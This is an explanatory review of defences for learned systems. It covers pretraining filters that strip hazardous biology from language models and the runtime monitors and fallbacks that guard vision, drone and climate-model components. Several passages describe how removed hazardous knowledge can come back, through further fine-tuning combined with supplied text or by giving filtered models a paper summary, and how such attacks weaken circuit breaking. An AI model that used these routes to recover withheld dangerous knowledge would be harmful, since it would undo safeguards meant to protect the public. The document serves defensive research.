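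OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* covers two open-weight models released in 2025. OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from their pretraining data, using filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. It then trained the larger model further, as an attacker might, and concluded that the model still did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. This result is consistent with the filters having helped, but only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data could show how much.

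Outsiders can't check much of this. O'Brien and colleagues list several developers that mention filtering, but note that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it judged success. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes their co-author Stella Biderman, who called the private companies "incredibly secretive" and attributed the secrecy to competition and copyright worries. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic filtering for safety, which suggests the practice is common but doesn't show how thorough the filtering is.

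### Mistakes by the classifier

A classifier can do well in tests and badly on the real collection. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The best, a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful, had an F1 score of 0.96. Running it on every document would have taken too much compute, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the first classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues think real web documents may have differed too much from the artificial ones, so the filter may itself have failed to extrapolate.

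Even a good classifier makes some errors. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, a small increase in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. They suggest lowering the threshold until the filter catches nearly all text on the filtered subject, then training a larger model to compensate for the harmless text lost. This improved the trade-off between removing the subject and preserving other abilities, but the most aggressive filters still reduced performance on everything. A lower threshold also cannot catch text that teaches a dangerous skill without appearing to be about the subject.

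### Useful knowledge lost nearby

Hazardous biology shares much of its content with ordinary biology. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology most. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the damage in the final stage by replacing deleted documents with others that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had passed. This kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant. Token filtering also helps because it can keep the harmless parts of a page.

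None of these methods helps a vaccine researcher who needs the removed knowledge. A developer could offer an unfiltered model to vetted users, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each combination of permitted subjects needs its own model. The post describes an alternative that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio, which adds a separate group of neurons for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, only those neurons change. Deleting the group afterwards removes most of the knowledge. Because each group can be kept or deleted, one training run with four subjects gives 16 possible models.

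In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its products. It also warns that some hazardous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

### How withheld knowledge returns

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information included with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. When they supplied the summary, the filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find similar text.

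They reply that someone who can find the text through the model can often find it without the model, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a published summary, but less so for combining many sources, where a capable model could save a lot of work. Circuit breaking gave better protection, because treated models failed to answer even when given the summary. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also decide which users may connect it to sensitive databases.

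Further training can also restore removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning much of it. Other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged. But none of the safeguards they tested, alone or together, withstood further training combined with supplied text.

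Rathi and Radford tested the same weakness by measuring how much further training their models needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text. They compared filtering with unlearning, which is meant to erase a subject from a trained model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model needed 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document removal.

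O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and creating truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. How much this would deter a well-funded group is unknown.

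A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. People originally worked out hazardous facts from more general science, so a model that knows the general science could in principle do the same. Rathi and Radford note that large models might also learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

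So far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, not less, both in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in Anthropic's work with removable neurons. But these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and both trends were measured on text prediction, which does not test whether a model can work out a missing fact through a long chain of reasoning. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They also argue that a model that had to reason at length about a missing subject would produce more text for a runtime monitor to examine.

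### Answers about a missing subject

A model trained without a subject still answers questions about it. Rathi and Radford asked their largest models how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning caused by a bacterial toxin. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering named other bacteria and toxins from fungi, the one trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal gave a repetitive account of dividing cells.

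Some of the wrong answers would be hard for a patient to recognise. When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the document-filtered model described it as a rare genetic condition of the pancreas. The answer was fluent and gave a precise figure for how many people have the disease. The unfiltered model correctly mentioned laser surgery and injections as treatments.

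If the filter removes material about weapons, a wrong answer may hinder an attacker, and the developer may find that acceptable. But filters rarely remove only material that ordinary users never ask about. If a filter removes too much virology, the model could invent an answer to a legitimate question about an infection. The developer therefore still has to teach the model to refuse, or put a monitor in front of it.

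To test whether a filtered model can learn to refuse, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

Token removal may help because the model only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. This gives the developer only coarse control. In a separate test, small models trained with token filtering were almost as good as an unfiltered model at telling medical text from other text, but clearly worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to allow questions about one and refuse the other would need a separate classifier.

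## Runtime monitors that accept or refuse each input

A component trained without foggy images still returns an answer in fog. A runtime monitor can stop the system from using that answer. How much the monitor helps depends on what engineers measure and how strict they make the check.

### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide monitors by what they check. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor tests whether the operating conditions are within the declared limits. It usually applies fixed rules to sensor readings, such as the aircraft's distance from the runway, so engineers can verify and certify it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor tests whether the input resembles the training data, using only properties of the input, such as an image's brightness. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the particular network it monitors is failing. It uses the network's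 internal signals or output, so it can run only after the network has processed at least part of the input.

Some OMS monitors compare the network's internal signals with those it produced when its answers were correct. Others reject low-confidence answers or check that successive answers are consistent. For example, a runway detected in one video frame should still be there in the next.

Take a clear daytime image of a runway from 2 nautical miles away, which all three monitors accept. Changing one thing at a time could make one monitor refuse it while the others still accept:

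| Change | ODD monitor (aircraft's position) | OOD monitor (image properties) | OMS monitor (internal signals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is 4 nautical miles away | Refuses, because the limit is 3 | Accepts, because brightness and detail are normal | Accepts, because the network still finds the runway |
| Thin fog | Accepts, because the position is the same | Refuses, because the image has too few sharp edges | Accepts, because the network still finds the runway |
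| The network picks out a road beside the runway | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses, because the signals differ from those for real runways |

The network is right in the first two rows, so the refusal discards a usable answer. It is wrong in the third, and all three monitors would accept the error if the road happened to produce the same internal signals as a runway.

Dario and colleagues run the monitors in series. The ODD and OOD monitors come first because they don't need the network, and the OMS monitor then checks the inputs they accept.

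Many researchers use "OOD detection" for all of these methods, including those that use internal signals. Dario and colleagues object that an odd internal signal can come from either an unusual input or a network error on an ordinary one. They therefore class any monitor that uses internal signals as OMS.

### A distance score, step by step

One widely used score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to the group's spread in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the internal features of image classifiers. The usual version today takes the features from the last layer before the class scores, and developers can add it to a finished network without retraining:

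1. Run the training images through the network and record the features φ(x) of each image x.
2. Average the features of each class c to get its centre, μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how widely the features vary around their class centres and which of them rise and fall together.
4. For a new input, compute the distance to every class centre and keep the smallest:

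D(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a network has only two features, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise together. One new image is 2 units above its nearest class centre on both features. Its distance, adjusted for the correlation, is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or about 4.4. A second image is 2 units above the centre on one feature and 2 below on the other. Its straight-line distance from the centre is the same, but its adjusted distance is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36, or 40, because the two features rarely move in opposite directions.

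The leverage that chemists use is the same kind of distance, but it is measured from a single centre, so a query can pass even if it falls in a gap in the middle of the data. Here each class has its own centre, so an input in the empty space between two classes is far from both centres.

Developers usually set the threshold by computing D for familiar images and choosing the value that 95% of the results fall below. If there is only one class and the two features in the example follow a bell-shaped distribution, that value is 5.99. With this threshold, the monitor accepts the first image and refuses the second.

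Real features often don't follow this distribution. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) studied classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the distance check on one accurate network accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar photographs in the NINCO test collection. The overall size of the network's features varied far more than a shared covariance allows for. The distance rose and fell with that size, so images with small features looked close to the training data whether or not they were familiar.

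This is why the monitor may accept a plain black image, which gives a network little to respond to and so produces small features. In a test on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, the monitor failed on a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. It failed on 5, 10 or 14 sets, depending on the network.

As a remedy, Müller and Hein divide each image's features by their overall length before computing anything else. With this change, the three networks passed all 17 tests, and the missed-detection rate on NINCO for the network in the first example fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five collections of unfamiliar images, the average rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The gain is worthwhile, but the monitor still accepts about a third of the images it should refuse.

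### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

As with the kernel boundary, setting the threshold on familiar inputs controls the false-alarm rate but not the missed-detection rate, which depends on the unfamiliar inputs the monitor receives.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether developers can do better. They built 24 monitors from four scoring methods and exposed each to nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. For each threat they chose thresholds using four different sets of examples. One of their criteria was

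g = √(share of wrong answers refused × share of correct answers accepted)

Developers got the best thresholds by combining familiar images with examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Without those examples, familiar images alone worked better than familiar images plus a mixture of other threats. The images in the mixture ranged from barely altered to completely foreign, and their scores spread so widely that the resulting threshold suited none of them.

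This is a problem for a safety argument, because a monitor has to handle threats that nobody foresaw. Dang and colleagues point out that engineers who had examples of a threat would normally add them to the component's training data. They also doubt that published results, many of which assume such examples are available, show how monitors will perform in service.

The criterion for choosing the threshold also matters. The team first tried the F1 score, which in 116 of 864 trials produced a monitor that refused every input. The usual 95% rule accepted more correct answers than a threshold chosen with g, but it also accepted more wrong ones and gave a worse balance between the two.

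### Rare inputs and false alarms

When out-of-distribution inputs are rare, most of even a good monitor's refusals are mistaken. Suppose 1% of inputs are out-of-distribution, and a monitor refuses 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly refuses 95 of the 100 that are out-of-distribution and mistakenly refuses 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of its 590 refusals are correct.

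In general, if π is the share of inputs that are out-of-distribution, m the missed-detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of refusals that are right is

π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a)

With the same monitor, 68% of refusals are right if one input in ten is unfamiliar, and 2% are right if one in a thousand is. To make half the refusals right when π is 1%, developers would have to loosen the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to just under 1%, which would also raise m.

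The monitor's acceptances are much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 accepted inputs are unfamiliar. False alarms may therefore be tolerable if a refusal causes little disruption. But on video at 15 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 45 false refusals a minute, probably in bursts because successive images look alike.

### Coverage and error

The base-rate calculation counts every unfamiliar input as one to refuse, even if the component would have handled it correctly. For the system as a whole, it is more useful to know what share of inputs the monitor accepts (its coverage) and how many of those the component gets wrong. Dang and colleagues trace research on this kind of rejection to Chow's 1970 work.

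Each threshold gives a coverage and an error rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives a curve. A stricter threshold always lowers coverage but doesn't always reduce error. For example, suppose ten inputs are ranked by score from most to least trustworthy, and the answers in fifth, ninth and tenth place are wrong. Accepting all ten gives an error rate of 30%. Refusing the last two cuts it to 12.5% at 80% coverage. Refusing three more raises it to 20%, because those three answers were correct and the wrong one in fifth place remains. To reach zero, the monitor has to refuse six of the ten inputs.

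Such a curve is easier to judge beside two reference lines, one for a perfect monitor and one for a monitor that refuses inputs at random. If a component is wrong on 20% of inputs, the perfect monitor reaches zero error at 80% coverage, while the random one leaves the error at about 20% at any coverage.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a small runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the ODD's geometric limits, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some outside those limits. An answer counted as correct only if the detector's box had an overlap of at least 70% with the true runway and the detector reported no other runway. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

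The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is higher when pixel values are more varied. It refused an image if any of these values was at the extremes of the training data. The OMS monitor grouped the detector's internal signals from correct detections on the training data, drew the smallest box that contained each group, and refused detections whose signals fell outside the boxes.

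The team reports the share of all images that were errors refused, errors accepted and correct answers refused. Simple arithmetic turns these into coverage and error:

| Monitors | Coverage | Error among accepted images | Share of refusals that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% | – |
| ODD | 79.5% | 19.6% | 22% |
| OOD | 80.9% | 19.9% | 21% |
| OMS | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 65.1% | 19.5% | 21% |
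| ODD and OMS | 72.3% | 17.6% | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 72.7% | 18.0% | 26% |
| All three | 59.2% | 17.7% | 24% |

If a monitor refused images at random, the model would be wrong on 20.2% of the refused images. The ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than chance on these images, and the OMS monitor did nearly twice as well as chance. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two removed another 13% of the images without lowering the error rate.

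Dario and colleagues draw the more favourable conclusion that the three monitors complement one another, because together they caught 48% of the errors, close to the sum of what each caught alone. However, three monitors that refused images independently and at random, at the same rates as the real ones, would have caught about 42%. The team does say that the monitors refuse too many images for use in a safety-critical system.

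The OOD monitor was much more active on damaged images. The team altered the test images in five ways at three levels of severity, none of which the ODD monitor could detect. Four of the 15 combinations show the range of results:

| Alteration | Detector wrong | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct answers refused by OOD monitor | Errors caught by OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
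| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The OOD monitor refused every image with defocus blur or noise, so it caught every error on them. Refusing them all is reasonable if such images are rare, as the team assumes. But the monitor refused only 19% of the images with medium frosted-glass blur, the same share as for undamaged images. That blur nearly doubled the detector's errors but evidently left the four properties almost unchanged.

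The OMS monitor missed most errors on damaged images. The team attributes this to the monitor's reliance on the network it checks, since whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. The design may also contribute. The monitor examines the signals behind each detection, so if noise makes the detector miss the runway, the monitor may have nothing to examine.

### The flight test

An ODD monitor made much more difference in a flight test at the German Aerospace Center. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, studied how a future air taxi could check for people on its landing site. They used a small neural network on a six-rotor drone to detect mannequins, which stood in for people, in images from a downward-facing camera.

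The team based the ODD on the available training data and on engineering judgement. It allowed heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, all inside a mapped boundary. The monitor calculated the drone's height by subtracting the ground level on a stored map from the drone's altitude measured by satellite positioning, so an error in the map would cause an error in the calculated height.

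The drone made 12 flights over an airfield in October 2022. Six deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 10 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second or tilting the camera by 45°. At 80 metres, a person covers about a quarter as many pixels as at 40.

The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 of them, which contained 684 mannequins. They then compared the detector's performance on all the labelled images with its performance on those inside the ODD:

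| Images | Detections that were mannequins (precision) | Mannequins detected (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD | 96% | 87% |

These declared limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, unlike those in the runway experiment, perhaps because several flights went far beyond the limits. For the same reason, the test gives little evidence of where exactly a limit should be. The detector might work as well at 55 metres as at 50. Because the team chose how many flights broke the limits, the share of images refused does not predict coverage in normal service.

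Inside the ODD, the detector still missed about one mannequin in eight, and for a landing aircraft, missing a person is more dangerous than a false detection. Torens and colleagues note that a drone can hover and examine many images before it lands, but this helps less if the detector keeps missing the same person. The team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so the test did not show whether a refusal would stop a landing in time.

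For the last flight, the team covered the drone's lens with three layers of transparent tape. The drone stayed within the limits on height, speed and angle, and the tape broke none of the ODD monitor's rules. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on other flights. But the measure of edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the comparison flights, so a monitor with a threshold between these values would have refused every blurred image and no clear one. The result shows why a system may need both kinds of monitor, although it comes from a single severe fault.

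### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Critics of OOD monitoring say it detects the wrong thing. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how many errors a perfect OOD monitor would catch. They simulated one using the labels that recorded which dataset each image came from, and tested it with two kinds of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images.

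When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the perfect monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and refused many correct answers. Some changes, such as brightening, have no clear point at which images become out-of-distribution. One network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% at the first level of brightening, then to 55% and 38%.

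Even the 7% figure makes OOD monitors look better than they are if unfamiliar inputs are rare in service. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half the images show new classes, a perfect OOD monitor catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% of the images show new classes, it catches 13%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. Using this measure changed the ranking of the six monitors they compared. For instance, a monitor that draws boxes around internal features caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. They also recommend fitting monitors only on training cases that the network gets right, since the cases it gets wrong are poor examples of safe inputs. For a simple box monitor,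 this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of refusals that were right. Dario and colleagues fitted their OMS monitor in the same way.

Counting errors is the right test when developers have labelled examples. But they have the fewest examples of conditions they didn't foresee, so a good score on known errors may not carry over to new ones. The runway OMS monitor, for example, gave useful results on ordinary images but poor ones on noisy images. There is also a case for refusing unfamiliar inputs as a precaution. The runway detector was right on 71% of the images with severe fog, which is too few for a pilot to rely on it.

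*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different definition of model scope, based on the internal features that the network's final stage depends on. Researchers would first identify these features. An input would then be out of scope if the features were missing, even if the image looked normal and the network's answer was confident. The paper presents this as a way to monitor the network's internal representation of the scene, which EASA's guidance lists as a monitoring target alongside inputs and outputs. Such a monitor could catch confident answers produced without these features, but a network might have the right features and still get the runway's position wrong.

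### Monitors with limits of their own

A learned monitor can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the component can, so it may need its own ODD, as Christensen and colleagues warned. The Mahalanobis monitors that accepted black images failed in this way. Their formula is simple enough to check by hand, but its inputs are features from the network being monitored. The monitor and the component can therefore fail on the same inputs, which makes their combined risk harder to estimate.

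Engineers can reduce the problem by putting the simplest checks first. A height limit requires no learning, but it depends on a working sensor. Brightness and edge measurements use fixed formulas, and only their permitted ranges come from data. If these checks remove the most obviously damaged images, the more complicated monitor that runs after them has a narrower range of inputs to handle. Dario and colleagues recommend this arrangement. The simple measurements can still miss changes that matter to the network, as they do with the frosted-glass blur.

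### Easy and hard outliers

Published detection rates depend heavily on which unfamiliar images researchers choose. Lee and colleagues reported that the full version of their method refused 96.4% of house-number pictures while accepting 95% of photographs from CIFAR-10, the dataset they had trained the network on. But house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and a component in service is more likely to receive unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training data.

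The missed-detection rate rises sharply as unfamiliar images become more similar to the training images. For one ImageNet network in Müller and Hein's tests, the improved Mahalanobis score missed 1.6% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. It missed 31.3% of NINCO and 62.0% of SSB-hard, whose categories closely resemble those in ImageNet. If a monitor missed 62% in the base-rate example, only 7% of its refusals would be correct, instead of 16%.

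Some benchmarks also make monitors look worse than they are. Most of the collections that Müller and Hein used contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes, so a monitor that correctly accepts one is scored as making an error. NINCO excludes such images, which makes its results easier to interpret.

Harder and cleaner image collections are an improvement, but people still choose the images, and Guérin and colleagues note that the images people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Developers can get more relevant figures by testing the hazards identified in their own system's safety analysis, as the German team did with the taped lens. Dang and colleagues' results also favour using examples of those hazards to set the threshold. Neither step gives a missed-detection rate for a hazard the analysis left out.

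## What the system does with a refused input

When a monitor refuses an input, a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler model, a safe stop or a person. The fallback has to be reliable, because false alarms also send it many inputs that the component would probably have handled correctly. If the other numbers in the risk-equation example stay the same, a fallback that fails on more than about 3% of the inputs it receives would make the system less safe than one with no monitor.

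### A learned correction in a climate model

The easiest fallback is a conventional model that is already running, because the system only has to stop adding the learned part. Climate researchers have tested this arrangement in detail. A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air, and a coarse model with columns 200 km wide cannot represent individual thunderstorms. Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, trained neural networks to correct such a model. They ran it while continually pulling it towards the results of a much more expensive model with a 3 km grid, and recorded the pull that each column needed:

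y = (x_fine − x) / τ

Here x is the column's state in the coarse model, x_fine is its state in the fine model, and τ is three hours. The networks learned to predict y from x, so the coarse model could later use the corrections without the fine model. In year-long runs, the corrected models' errors in average land temperature were 6% to 26% lower than the uncorrected model's.

A network that predicts well on stored data can still fail here, because each correction changes the state that the network receives at the next step. A simple model shows how this feedback can get out of control. Let d be a column's deviation from the state it should be in. At each step the physics removes a share k of the deviation, and the network adds a small error b plus a further error c·d, which grows as the column becomes less familiar:

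d_next = (1 − k + c)d + b

With k = 0.10 and c = 0.05, the deviation settles at 20 times b. Raising c to 0.12 makes the deviation grow by at least 2% a step, so it doubles within 35 steps. If a monitor then switches the correction off, b and c become zero and the deviation shrinks by 10% a step. The lane-following network fails in a similar way when it drifts away from its training data.

Kwa and colleagues had taken precautions against this. They removed the top 25 of the model's 79 levels from the network's inputs, because the corrections near the ground were as sensitive to those levels as to nearby air. Earlier research had found that humidity high up can vary with the storms below, so a network can learn to treat the effect as the cause. They also limited the size of each correction to about three times the largest in the training data. This prevents a single extreme correction but not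 a steady build-up, because heating at the limit of 0.002°C per second adds about 7°C in an hour. With these precautions, the corrected model ran for a full year. When they also corrected the winds, temperature errors grew quickly within the first week and the simulation eventually became unstable.

### Switching the correction off

In *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022) kept the wind corrections and added a monitor. At every time step, a one-class support vector machine compared each atmospheric column with the training data. If a column was unfamiliar, the software dropped the correction and used only the model's physics there. The team set the threshold at the lowest score of any training column, so the monitor would have accepted every training column.

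They compared seven simulations with the fine model. The errors are for temperature about 1.5 km up, rainfall, and the total water vapour in a column:

| Correction | Monitor | Columns refused | Temperature error (°C) | Rainfall error (mm/day) | Water vapour error (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (physics alone) | – | – | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Without winds | None | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
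| Without winds | Support vector machine, temperature | 2.5% | 1.97 | 1.49 | 3.65 |
| With winds | None (crashed after 38 days) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
| With winds | Min-max box, temperature | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| With winds | Support vector machine, temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| With winds | Support vector machine, temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

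The last version ran for the full year, and its three errors were 27%, 30% and 15% lower than those of physics alone. Its monitor refused half of all columns but would have refused none of the training data, so the running model had moved far from the conditions in which the network had learned. When the team varied the threshold, the errors were lowest when the monitor refused between 40% and 60% of columns. But adding the monitor to the correction without winds, which was already stable, slightly increased all three errors.

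The min-max box also prevented the crash, but its temperature error was more than three times that of the support vector machine that refused 40% of columns. The two had similar refusal rates, and Sanford and colleagues attribute the difference in error to timing. Without a monitor, the upper air over the tropics became steadily too warm before a sudden spike ended the run. The box refused columns only once they were outside the training ranges, when the warming was already established. It then refused nearly every column near the equator, which kept the warming from worsening but did not reverse it. The support vector machine detected the unusual temperature profiles early enough to prevent the warming. Another support vector machine, with kernels four times as wide, also acted late.

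Switching the correction off abruptly created sharp boundaries between neighbouring columns, often where the corrections were largest. Fading it out instead made the maps smoother and usually reduced the temperature error a little, but slightly increased the water vapour error.

The team later traced the crash to a software error. Its code had applied the wind corrections upside down, so the correction for the lowest level went to the highest. The same error explains the instability that Kwa and colleagues reported, and once the team fixed it, wind corrections no longer made the model unstable. The 2022 experiment is therefore poor evidence that wind corrections need a monitor, but it shows a monitor limiting the damage from a fault that nobody knew about.

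The monitor was still useful in the repaired model, where it refused about 21% of columns. The researchers trained several networks that differed only in their random starting values. The monitor reduced the worst network's errors by up to 60%, depending on the quantity measured, and left the best network about as accurate as before. This benefit is smaller than preventing a crash, but it is valuable if developers cannot tell beforehand which network will do badly.

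### Mixing instead of switching

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, combined a learned model of storms with the conventional one instead of choosing between them. Their network also predicts its own error. The software ranks that prediction against those on validation data, as a percentile q, and gives the network a weight of

λ = 1 − (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

with λ kept between 0 and 1. The conventional model receives the rest. With p₀ = 10 and p₁ = 60, the network has full control up to the 10th percentile, half at the 35th and none from the 60th.

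The network's average weight was 67% in the running climate model, compared with the 35% expected if the inputs had resembled the validation data. The network had trained on output from a different climate model, yet it predicted that its own errors would be smaller in the new model than on data from the old one. Heuer and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the inputs shifted considerably, and suspect that the network may be overconfident. If so, the fallback may have too little influence where it is most needed.

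In one-year runs, the mixture had a rainfall error of 0.387 mm a day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional model and 0.600 for a network alone. The team had chosen this mixture because it did best on that measure. Over 20 years, the errors were almost the same, at 0.380 for the mixture and 0.382 for the conventional model.

The fallback did not keep the simulation stable for long either. The original versions became unstable after 1.5 to 3 simulated years. The team then trained the network further with random noise added to its inputs, which made it respond smoothly to slightly altered conditions. After that, both the mixture and the network alone ran for 20 simulated years.

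Other groups have also made stable runs easier to achieve. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) put six network designs into a climate model and obtained stable runs with several of them. Adding more input variables reduced drift in one design but made another completely unstable.

Those runs used sea temperatures close to today's, and a warmer world is still harder to simulate. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) concludes that generalising to an unseen climate while staying stable and accurate in a running model is distinctly harder. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) argues that learned climate components are still not robust outside their training distribution. Falling back on a conventional model can help, but Heuer and colleagues point out that theirs may take over more often as the climate warms,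 and that its errors differ from the network's. Some of the difference between a simulated present and a simulated future could then come from using the conventional model more often.

### A battery model near the edge of its data

In *Robust Data-Driven Error Compensation for a Battery Model* (2020), Gesner, Kirschbaum and colleagues applied the same idea to electric cars. They first tested it on ten invented functions, with a network trained on 20 points from each. Setting the network's output to zero outside a one-class boundary cut the average error from 2.77 to 1.50. Zero was a good fallback here because the team had designed the functions to oscillate around zero.

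For a real battery, they started with a conventional circuit model that predicts voltage. A network predicted the circuit model's error from the current, the temperature, the charge and its own previous output, so its mistakes could feed back as they do in a climate model. Outside the boundary, the software reduced the correction gradually instead of setting it to zero. The team tested the result on five drives near the edge of the training data. The two columns use different scales:

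| Model | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit model alone | 0.56 | 0.0159 |
| With learned correction | 0.37 | 0.0167 |
| With correction limited by support vector machine | 0.38 | 0.0152 |
| With correction limited by convex hull | 0.51 | 0.0158 |

The unlimited correction reduced the average error but made the largest errors slightly worse. The support vector machine kept nearly all of the improvement and lowered the largest error by 9%. The convex hull refused too many inputs and lost about three-quarters of the improvement. Five drives are a small test, but the results show why developers should check rare large errors separately from the average.

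### Simplex and run-time assurance

In a simulation, the physics can take over at any moment. A moving vehicle may already be too close to an obstacle to stop. Engineers address this with run-time assurance, in which trusted software supervises an untrusted component and overrides it when necessary. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts:

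- an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network
- a baseline controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified
- a decision module, which engineers have also verified and which switches control from the first to the second

The baseline controller can guarantee safety only if it takes over in time. Engineers therefore work out its recoverable region, the set of states from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the advanced controller's next action would take the system out of that region. Unlike an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks the input, the module checks the proposed action, so it allows harmless actions and blocks dangerous ones whether or not the input is unusual.

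For a vehicle whose baseline controller simply brakes, the region depends on speed and distance. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a takes v²/(2a). The vehicle also covers vt during any delay t before it brakes, so it needs a clear distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres to stop. A half-second delay before braking raises the total to 60 metres, and a full second raises it to 70. A monitor that waits until the obstacle is 50 metres away will therefore refuse the input too late, even if its decision is correct. The learned component may also be accelerating the car during the delay. If the car gains speed at 2 m/s² for half a second, it needs about 65 metres instead of 60.

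Because the system can move between checks, designers make it switch before it reaches the edge of the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the region by the furthest the system could move between two checks. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, switches if the robot could leave the safe region within two checking periods. A robot that barely passes one check therefore still has a full period at the next check before it could leave the region.

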